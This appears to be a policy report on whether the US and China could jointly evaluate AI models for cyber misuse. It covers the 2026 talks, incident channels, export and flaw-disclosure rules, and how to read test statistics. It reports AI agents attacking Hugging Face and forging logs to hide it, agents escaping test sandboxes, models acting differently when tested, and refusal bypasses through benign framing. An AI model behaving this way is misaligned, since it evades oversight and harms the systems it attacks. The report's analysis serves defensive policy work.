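The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to set out the steps an attacker would take and to state their assumptions. The choice of test depends on those assumptions. A company worried about criminals using its own model would give the model to beginners and measure how much further they got with it than without it. A government worried about a foreign state with a stronger model would test the best foreign model it could obtain against copies of its own power stations. A good result in one test gives little reassurance about the other danger.

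Chen Yixin's article is the best evidence that Beijing has foreign states in mind. China's draft export controls also fit this reading, because they restrict only what foreigners can obtain. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and two universities, is also written from the defender's side. It starts from attacks that are becoming stealthier and changing faster, and from China's urgent wish for strong security.

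Lu and colleagues devote their whole report to terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. Xiao stresses that such groups can adapt an existing advanced model instead of developing their own. Li defines non-state actors broadly enough to include companies, universities, charities and loose alliances of hackers. A test based on his definition would have to consider insiders with expert knowledge. Most Western company thresholds neglect these insiders and focus on beginners.

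Scientists from both countries have endorsed the concern about non-state attackers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes a meeting in London in April where they signed a joint statement. The statement warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. That forecast runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge. The signatories speak for themselves, not for their governments.

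Western governments think about foreign states too. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. Both have some reason to worry. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. American consultants have urged Washington to speed up its own AI-driven offence. A government that prepares such attacks has reason to keep its most realistic tests secret, even if it also wants to stop criminals.

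Chinese officials may also worry about attacks that no person ordered. According to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report, AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns. This fits the framework's entry on unprompted attacks, and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have encountered this danger in their own tests.

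Xiao identifies a related disagreement over whether to judge risk by the intentions of whoever holds a model or by the model's effect on the whole system. Someone who judges by intentions could accept a powerful hacking model held by a friendly government and object to the same model abroad. Xiao argues that when Britain renamed its institute and Washington strengthened its center, the emphasis on national security made cooperation harder. The same criticism applies to Chen Yixin's article, published six months after Xiao's chapter.

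Each government's demands on its own companies would be better evidence than its speeches. If Beijing required Chinese developers to withhold hacking capabilities from Chinese customers, fear of a foreign state could hardly explain the rule.

### Similar lists and different priorities

Two governments can both list cyberattack as a risk and still disagree about what to do first. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that the planning stage determines which effects assessors emphasize and how much risk they accept. People have therefore made many of the political choices before a test begins. The paper, which has a co-author from Concordia AI in Beijing, also finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of advanced AI, so even two teams with the same priorities could choose different tests.

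There is good evidence that the two sides' priorities differ in ways the lists don't show. Chen Yixin puts political security ahead of cyberattack, and the registration standard requires testing for political content but not for hacking. TC260 counts foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk, which no Western government would accept as a subject for a joint safety test. In its opening principles, TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point for governance.

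Chinese and Western researchers can also mean different things by "misuse." Li's chapter in the report by Lu and colleagues covers how non-state groups might misuse AI. He lists nine methods, including data poisoning, back doors, model theft and prompt injection. Nearly all are attacks on AI systems or their data, rather than the phishing and malware an American reader would expect, though Li sees them as routes to harm beyond the systems themselves. A Chinese team and a Western team could therefore both agree to "test for misuse" and make entirely different plans.

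Chinese writers also disagree among themselves, which is evidence against a single Chinese set of priorities. Martin reports that Framework 3.0 identifies loss of control as a core risk, but AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over highly general AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. That ranking came before Framework 3.0 and the agent incidents of July 2026, so opinions may have changed. Sun is less hostile to export controls than TC260 is. He thinks the current rules mostly serve technological competition but also help keep powerful models from unidentified users, and he would put such models under multilateral controls.

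Priorities differ within the United States too. SCSP (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that in September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a conspiracy that would benefit only China. The two governments were closer to each other on this question than either was to Anthropic, since each wanted to keep developing AI quickly, partly because of the other.

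Some pressures are bringing Chinese and Western priorities closer together. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Tsinghua report, considers misuse by non-state groups more technical and less ideological than most disputes between Beijing and Washington. That is plausible for a stolen bank password but less so for AI-generated rumours. Xiao groups such rumours with cyberattack as a near-term risk, but officials in Beijing and Washington would define them very differently.

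Governments reveal their priorities when those priorities conflict. If the Chinese regulator held back a model for being too good at hacking, even though its political answers were perfect, that would be strong evidence that AI-enabled attack had become a priority in its own right. The US government would face a comparable choice if an American model failed a safety test for hacking ability while a Chinese competitor was about to release an equally capable model.

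## What governments have discussed and tested together so far

The presidents of the United States and China discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, and the two governments agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their published statements contain no plan to test a model together. Western and allied governments have run joint tests without China, including some on hacking.

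### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed holding official AI talks at their Beijing summit in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that they had agreed to hold such talks but had announced few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalizing it. Both accounts can be right if the presidents agreed in principle and left the agenda to their officials.

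According to Chow, concern in both capitals had grown after Anthropic released Mythos in April. Former American officials saw another reason to talk. Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI, and that cutting it off would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That remark would give Chinese officials good reason to say little about any weakness a hacking test exposed.

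Two American proposals from early September come closest to addressing cyber misuse of anything reported about the 2026 talks. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, attributes them to an anonymous source briefed on the plans. The United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. For example, OpenAI might notice a gang using its models to look for vulnerable hospital mail servers, ban the accounts and warn Moonshot to expect the same people. Sharing such warnings would make misuse easier to detect, but neither company would learn how well the other's model can hack.

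The same source said that Washington feared a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos and planned to raise its complaint that Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, so the source was roughly right about the timing. But only one side made the proposals, and neither appears in the outcomes the two governments later announced.

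In New York, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent then told CNBC that he wanted protocols that would give both sides a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state groups in cyberspace, according to now 財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Framework 3.0 and Western companies' policies both include those two dangers, so the two sides already had some common ground. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said that laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

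Chinese accounts of the meeting were much shorter. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has a single sentence on AI, at the end of a report on trade. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in 2024. The ministry said further work would continue under the same mechanism. Trade negotiators therefore handled the talks, and none of these accounts mentions a role for CAISSI, TC260 or any other body that tests models or writes standards for them.

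### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) gives China's eight points in full, and AI is the seventh. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version.

| Point | American statement | Chinese statement |
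|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The two versions match closely except in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. Agreeing to the phrase may have been only a courtesy to a president who favours it, but it could cause trouble in a technical agreement. An official who took "super intelligence" literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced models, and not a gang's use of a small, free model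 to shut down a hospital.

Apart from the channel, the two governments promised only to exchange views on AI, which does not require either to run tests, share results or change domestic rules. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

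Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington is therefore unlikely to accept a shared threshold that binds American companies. A joint test could still be possible, since two governments can compare results and each decide what to do about them.

### Shenzhen in November

The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, when Bessent spoke in New York before leaving for Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that both sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

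凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) paraphrases the offer slightly differently in Chinese, as an exchange of *guifan* for testing large models. The word can mean norms or technical specifications. Companies may have to meet a specification, whereas a best practice is advice. The wording is the broadcaster's, so it doesn't show that Beijing wanted anything more formal. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, but the report of his speech doesn't mention testing.

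Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, and for AI to remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

Bessent described a more definite result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said the presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account includes no separate military agreement, although Xi's remark about human control is broad enough to cover one. Bessent also said that keeping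 an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

Neither account of the Shenzhen summit mentions a joint test, a common threshold or an exchange of test results. Neither describes a separate session of the new dialogue, which was due that month, or confirms that officials compared testing methods as Bessent had expected. They may have done so in private, but the only public evidence is Bessent's forecast, made nine days before the summit. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

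Exchanging best practices could still help both countries improve their tests. An American tester could explain why CAISI switches off a model's outer filters before measuring its hacking skill, and a Chinese tester could describe how Shanghai AI Laboratory mixes harmless machines with flawed ones. However, neither would have seen the other run a test, so neither could judge whether the other's reported scores were sound.

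### What an incident channel does

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs named contacts on each side, an agreed way of classifying incidents and procedures for emergencies. It would help the two governments establish the facts and each other's intentions early in a crisis, when the main danger is that one misjudges the other. In his view, they can set it up without trusting each other first, because they only need to admit that they share some weaknesses.

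Suppose an AI agent starts switching off pumps at a water company in Chengdu, and engineers trace the commands to rented servers in Virginia. China's contact calls the American contact, gives the times and network addresses, and asks whether the US government is behind the attack. The American contact reaches the company that owns the servers, which finds that a customer's agent has gone out of control and shuts it down. The American contact passes this on, giving the Chinese government a reason not to retaliate for the hour Chengdu spent without water.

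In this scenario, a capability evaluation months earlier could have shown the developer that the agent was able to take over industrial equipment. A different test might have shown that it sometimes did so without being asked. Either result could have led the developer to restrict the agent before anyone in Chengdu lost water, but neither would have told a Chinese official that night whether the attack was deliberate. A channel is therefore no substitute for an evaluation, and governments could have a good channel while knowing nothing about each other's models.

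A channel also depends on someone noticing the attack. According to the Reuters report of early September, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by forging logs. Reuters also reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. It is not obvious that anyone would have used the channel if the website had been Chinese. The hijacking was an AI incident, but the original American proposal covered only incidents that could threaten national security.

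Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, finds it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Existing guidance does not settle either question. If a chatbot gave a user hacking advice, a Chinese official following TC260's emergency guidelines would class this as a content incident. An American official would more likely see it as a failure of safeguards against cyber misuse, and might not consider it worth reporting.

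A government might also fail to answer an alert. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told them that the two countries could easily set up an alert system but might not use it effectively. He also pointed out that the plan leaves out private companies. That is a serious gap, because in most incidents the developer or the hosting company will have the logs, and officials can pass on only what the company gives them.

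Even a quick answer through the channel may be false. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway AI agent, and the other side would have little way to check the claim before it had to respond. Test results are easier to check, at least when the model is open-weight, because a second team can run the same tasks.

### Joint tests without China

Governments first discussed this subject together at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, where China signed a declaration that named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with developers on testing advanced models before and after release.

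A year later, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, which covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages on one of Meta's Llama models. The second, in early 2025, tested how well safeguards held up in ten languages, including Mandarin, although no Chinese government body took part. Neither exercise had much to do with hacking.

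The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led on cybersecurity. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The testers gave both open-weight and closed models tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored.

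The exercise is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous agents were in 2025, but it is a useful precedent. If two institutes get different scores because their elicitation methods differ, it is better for them to discover this on public tasks, where nobody has a secret to protect, than in an argument over whether a model is safe to release.

Britain and the United States have gone further as a pair. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including the models' cyber skills. Their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was a fully joint evaluation of offensive capability, and both governments published findings. Because the model's weights were open, the institutes could have done the work without help from Beijing, and a Chinese institute could do the same with an American open-weight model. Such tests produce knowledge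 about another country's models, but they do little to help the testing country and the developer's country agree on what a result means.

### Contacts between researchers

Outside government, Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree on the danger than to measure it together. The April meeting in London that brought together Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin produced a warning about non-state cyberattackers. A conference in Singapore a year earlier, which also included Chinese researchers, produced a shared list of research priorities, including ways to assess risk. Both documents could give officials a starting point, but neither contains test results.

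Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI both ran CyBench on the same release of DeepSeek-R1, apparently without coordinating. This seems to be the closest that Chinese and American testers have come to a common experiment. CAISI measured a score about ten percentage points higher, and the two teams would have to compare their settings and run records to find out why.

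## Which parts of a cyber evaluation could be shared

China and Western governments could share some parts of a hacking test and withhold the rest. Two institutes could agree on how to count successes without showing each other any attack code. They could also swap advice on isolating a test network without naming the models they tested.

### Three views on testing together

The case for joint tests starts with a shared threat, because criminals can download a Chinese model and use it to attack hospitals in either the United States or China. A 2026 publication from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that neither government can contain such misuse alone and urges them to begin by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They would have existing findings to build on, since Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Shanghai AI Laboratory's results on extreme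 risks were similar to his company's.

Joint tests would also be harder to dismiss. A Chinese official can ignore an American report on a Chinese model's weak safeguards because an American agency wrote it. That would be harder if Chinese staff had chosen half the tasks and watched the runs.

Opponents reply that testing a model's offensive ability also improves it. To bring out a model's full ability, evaluators build better tools and prompts, and they record the step at which each attack fails. That record shows anyone who wants a better attacker what to fix. A task that a computer can score can also be used for training, because a model that tries it thousands of times and is rewarded for each success will learn to hack. Zhipu used much the same method to train GLM-5.3 to find flaws. A government that shares a realistic cyber range may therefore be helping others train models to attack.

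There is also a political objection. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up. A joint test imposes no limit by itself, but a shared pass mark could become one.

The third option is for each side to run its own tests and then compare methods or results, without sharing models, tools or newly found flaws. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI did when they separately ran CyBench on DeepSeek-R1. Their scores differed by ten points, a gap that would have been much easier to explain if they had agreed beforehand on tools and the number of attempts. But neither side can check the other's figures for a closed model, and a government could leave out an embarrassing result.

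### What each part would reveal

The best of these views depends on the part of the evaluation. It can also depend on whether the evaluation tests if an AI system can be attacked or if it can carry out attacks.

| Part | What sharing it could reveal | Starting from protection of AI systems | Starting from offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers and targets a government fears | Easy to share | Share only for ordinary crime |
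| Tasks | Material for training a better attacker | Share mock offices and planted instructions | Share public tasks; keep new ones |
| Elicitation | How to get the most out of a model | Share with the model's developer | Share budgets; keep tools and prompts |
| Model access | The model's weights, or its behaviour without filters | Remote access is often enough | Testers need an unfiltered model |
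| Containment | Weak points in a laboratory's own network | Share general designs and past failures | The same |
| Scoring | Very little | Share fully | Share fully |
| Discovered flaws | A way into real systems | Tell the AI developer | Tell the maker of the software |
| Publication | Which models are easiest to misuse | Publish after repairs | Publish scores, without working attacks |

A threat model describes who attacks what, and how. One such as "a beginner with a downloaded model attacks a clinic's mail server" gives away nothing, but a government that explained how it expects an enemy to reach its power stations would tell that enemy where to look. Hijacking scenarios are safer to share because they can use an invented company and a shopping agent. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that covers data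 leaks and false answers. Western testers could contribute tasks on leaks without disclosing anything about hacking.

The elicitation method is the part of an offensive test most worth keeping secret, but scores are hard to compare without knowing it. Both teams could use simple, public tools, such as the UK institute's Inspect software, which Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used. They would then disclose the number of attempts, the time and the computing power, but keep their best prompts secret. The scores would understate what a determined attacker could do, but both teams would be measuring much the same thing.

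Access to a model is simple to arrange when its weights are public, but access to a closed model can end suddenly. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reported in July 2026 that a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. The directive effectively disabled both models for every customer, so a joint programme built around either one would have stopped that day.

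Remote access would let outsiders test a closed model without receiving its weights, but the developer could watch every request and learn the testers' methods. A capability evaluation would also require the developer to switch off its filters for a foreign government, which few developers would do willingly. A hijacking test can leave the filters on, because the testers want to protect the product as customers use it.

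Containment is the best candidate for early sharing. After the July incidents in which agents under test reached real systems, each country has a direct interest in the other's test networks being secure. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan asked, "How do you actually build sandboxes that are actually going to constrain these models?" A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program safely. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he also suggested exchanges on models that behave differently once they recognize a test. Once a laboratory has fixed the flaw that let an agent escape, an account of the escape would help the other side considerably and reveal little about the model's best attacks. The same barriers have to stop an agent whether an outsider hijacked it or it tried to escape unprompted.

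Publishing evaluation results helps both attackers and defenders. A hospital can use a ranking of open models by hacking skill to see what it should prepare for, but a gang can also use it to choose which model to download. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory already publish such scores, so a joint table would add little danger. Publishing complete records of successful attacks would add much more, because readers could repeat the attacks.

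### Safeguard tests are easier to share

In a safeguard evaluation, a tester can ask for help with a crime without knowing how to commit it. Writing the request "Write a program that locks a hospital's files" takes no hacking skill, so two governments could exchange a thousand such requests and reveal almost nothing about their own abilities. The tests also don't require a cyber range. Chinese providers already run refusal tests before they register a service, so adding questions about hacking would be a small change.

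The results of a cyber evaluation are more sensitive than the questions. Suppose testers send a model 200 requests and 12 succeed, all because the testers claimed to be repairing their own server. The 6% failure rate is harmless to publish, but publishing the wording that worked would let anyone use it immediately. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can block that wording and the testers can publish it later. Nobody can fix every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so the wording could keep working for years.

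Testers could therefore give working prompts only to the developer and exchange refusal rates by type of request. A rival government could still learn from these rates where a model was weak. If a model refused 98% of requests for phishing emails but only 60% of requests for exploits, a spy would know to try exploits first. Sharing refusal rates is less risky than sharing the results of a capability test, though, because the spy would still have to find a prompt that worked and a model capable of the task.

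The two sides would also have to agree on which requests a model should refuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly criminal requests but none of the exploit-development tasks without criminal framing. A security engineer might send one of those same tasks to check her employer's software. If the Chinese team counts her request as harmless and the American team counts it as dangerous, they will report different refusal rates for the same behaviour.

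### Chinese and American rules on flaws and hacking tools

China's main rules on software flaws took effect in September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital laws lists them as in force (*Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*). In *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Duan and Xie (2021), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explain that a company that provides a network product must report its flaws to the industry ministry within two days and repair them promptly. They say the rules also bar organizations and individuals that look for flaws from giving undisclosed information about them to anyone abroad except the product's provider.

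Accounts differ on whether someone who finds a flaw must also report it to the state. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds one must do so, and Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, introduced a podcast by saying that researchers have 48 hours to report. Duan and Xie write that only product providers must report within two days, and that others are encouraged to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also describes reporting as a duty of vendors, and cites the article of the rules that creates this duty. The narrower reading, that only providers must report, is better supported. For a joint test the difference may matter little, because a Chinese state institute would probably report what it found anyway.

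Lawfare's introduction argues that the rules help the state stockpile flaws for offensive operations. Early reporting also has a defensive use, since a ministry that hears of a flaw can warn power companies before criminals find it. An American tester cannot tell from the rules how the ministry will use a particular report.

American export law concentrates on tools and know-how. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to 6 August 2026, lets companies send certain hacking-related items abroad without a licence, but generally not to government users in the regulation's Country Group D, which includes China. "Government" covers state-run research institutions and people acting on a government's behalf, so it would probably cover a Chinese public laboratory. An exception for some national emergency response teams applies only to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, according to HSF Kramer's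 *Bureau of Industry Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021).

BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that administers these export rules, explains in its *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) that they control software for creating, delivering or directing "intrusion software", and the know-how for developing it. They do not control the exploit itself or information about the discovery of a flaw, and they do not apply to published software or technology. Military hacking tools may come under separate rules.

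One of BIS's examples resembles a joint workshop. An American expert may train the security team of a company in a restricted country to respond to attacks, but needs a licence if officials of that country's government join the class and the expert shares controlled tools or know-how. Running a testing tool from a server in the United States is not an export, so American testers could attack a shared range from there, provided they did not install the tool on a Chinese machine or send its code.

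A US agency may be freer than a company to share a controlled tool, because another exception covers exports by the US government or on its behalf. For CAISI, the obstacle may therefore be more political than legal. Anthropic would need its own exception or a licence.

China may soon have its own export rules on AI hacking tools. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), an AFP report on the October draft, describes a proposed ban on exporting 14 technologies, including malware generators, and restrictions on 26 more, including hacking tools. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) gives 15 November as the deadline for comments.

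The draft would restrict remote testing less than testing on a locally installed copy. According to EconoTimes, using a model through a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, but sending a restricted technology abroad for local installation would. The controls would not cover technologies that developers have already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could therefore keep testing Chinese models whose weights are already public, but it is less clear how the draft would treat the first upload of a new model.

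Foreign evaluators would not get access to some of the systems most worth protecting. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed ban includes core technologies of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. A foreign team could learn a great deal from trying to hijack such an agent, but Beijing has good reason to refuse, as Washington would if the agent were American.

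### When the test finds a zero-day vulnerability

Suppose a Chinese state institute and CAISI run the same open-weight model against copies of a mail server made by a Finnish company. The testers expect the model to use a flaw that the company fixed in 2023, but the logs show that on the third day it found a zero-day vulnerability and used it to get in.

If the flaw turns up in Shanghai, the institute can tell the Finnish company at once but must not tell the Americans. The institute may break this rule before anyone in Shanghai has read the log if the two teams automatically copy their logs to a shared folder. If the flaw turns up at CAISI instead, American export rules allow the team to tell the company. The rules also don't restrict sharing news of the flaw alone, so CAISI could probably tell its Chinese partner too. But it would very likely decline, because that would give another state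 a way into thousands of working mail servers.

| Who receives the information | If the Chinese team finds the flaw | If the American team finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the software | Allowed, even if the maker is foreign | Allowed, when the aim is to repair the flaw |
| Partner team in the other country | Forbidden while the flaw is undisclosed | Bare news uncontrolled; tools and know-how may need a licence |
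| The finder's own government | Encouraged, and probable for a state institute | The export rules create no duty to report |
| The public | Normally only after the maker has acted, with advice on protection | Export rules do not cover published information, but early release would endanger users |

The Chinese government may learn of the flaw even if the American team tells only the Finnish company. If the Chinese rules apply to the company, perhaps because it sells the server in China, it must report the flaw to the ministry within two days. If the repair takes 30 days, the ministry will know about the flaw for at least 28 days before it is fixed. American testers might therefore hesitate to tell the company, but they should still tell it, because a criminal with the same open-weight model may find the same flaw, and staying silent would leave every user exposed to attack.

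Software makers need to hear about flaws quickly because attackers often exploit them before a fix is available. A November essay by the writer Chang Che, summarized by InternetUA, cites a finding by Google's incident responders that attackers begin using new flaws an average of seven days before the official fix. Requiring both governments to approve a report to the software maker would lengthen that period. It would be safer to agree in advance that whichever team finds a flaw tells the maker immediately and the partner team only once the fix is public. Each team would keep its raw logs to itself until then.

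Sharing findings is only slightly simpler when the evaluation is about protecting AI systems. If the test uncovers a flaw in Kimi's agent software, the American team can tell its maker, Moonshot, directly, but Moonshot would then presumably have to report it to the ministry. If the Chinese team finds a flaw in Claude's software, it can tell Anthropic but not CAISI, which would learn of the flaw only if Anthropic passed the information on.

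### A test limited to old flaws

Two teams could avoid most of these restrictions by using only flaws that vendors have already disclosed and patched. China's ban on sending undisclosed flaws abroad would not apply, and US export controls would not cover the published descriptions. Each team could build its own copy of the cyber range from public instructions, run the same open-weight model and exchange only the scores.

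The teams would still need to be careful with unpublished tools. The Chinese rules also forbid people who find flaws from publishing or providing programs made specifically for harmful attacks, so neither team should expect to receive the other's exploit code. Old flaws can still be dangerous too. Che's essay cites figures on a serious flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. A week after the flaw became public, American operators had repaired more than a quarter of vulnerable services and Chinese operators only 4%. A working exploit would still have succeeded against most of the unrepaired services.

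The larger drawback is that the test could not show whether a model can discover previously unknown flaws, the ability that worries many Western developers most. It could show whether the model can recognize an outdated server, exploit a known weakness and move to the next machine, which is most of what an ordinary criminal needs. A high score could also come from memorized code, as in Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, although that code would be just as useful to a criminal gang.

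A test built on known flaws can still reveal a new one by accident, as with the Finnish mail server. The scoring software should recognize only the planned routes. If the model gets in another way, the software would flag the run for local review and leave the details out of the shared results. This would still disclose a little, because the other team would learn that one run was missing from the count, but not how the model got in.

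### Why three successes in thirteen say so little

In Irregular's test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. That is 23%, but 13 scenarios are too few for the figure to be precise. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a plausible range for the true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successes (3/13), n is the number of scenarios (13), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is centred on 29% with a margin of 21 percentage points, so it runs from about 8% to 50%. The result is therefore consistent with a model that would complete anywhere from one in 12 such scenarios to half of them.

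Even that range assumes that the 13 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks people care about. Irregular chose and built them, drawing on real incidents, so the range doesn't measure how well they represent attacks on hospitals in China or banks in Britain. Narrowing the margin to about ten points would take roughly 70 scenarios, which would still need to be representative of those attacks.

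Suppose a Chinese team reports three successes in 13 and an American team testing the same model reports six. The American interval, about 23% to 71%, overlaps widely with the Chinese one, so chance alone could easily explain the gap. A politician who saw only the two scores might still accuse the Chinese team of hiding half the model's ability.

Retries can produce a much bigger gap. If a model has a 10% chance of completing each scenario on each independent try, a team that allows one try will record an average of 1.3 successes in 13 scenarios. A team that allows ten tries and counts any success will record about 8.5, because the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Both teams would be reporting honestly on the same model. Teams therefore have to fix the number of tries and the limits on time and computing power before anyone sees a result, or they could keep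 going until they got the answer they wanted.

Running more attempts helps less than it appears to when comparing models. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic recorded 50 successes for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, each in 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Even if every attempt were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about three percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to six in Mythos Preview's. The attempts are probably not independent, because the test makes ten attempts at each of only 41 flaws, and a model that exploits a flaw once will often do it again.

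Two teams that test separately could write down the rules beforehand: which model file, which tools, how many tries, what counts as success, and how to treat refusals and cheating. To keep new tasks secret, each team could exchange a digital fingerprint of its task files before the run. The fingerprint does not reveal the tasks, but it will no longer match if someone later changes a file. An inspector both teams trust could then check the files without either team publishing them.

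### What researchers have proposed

Few published proposals go as far as a full joint test of offence. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Officials could use a public case to practise, even if exchanging news reports taught them little. If both sides classified the Hugging Face attack separately and then compared their answers, they would find out whether they mean the same thing by an AI incident before they had to respond to one quickly.

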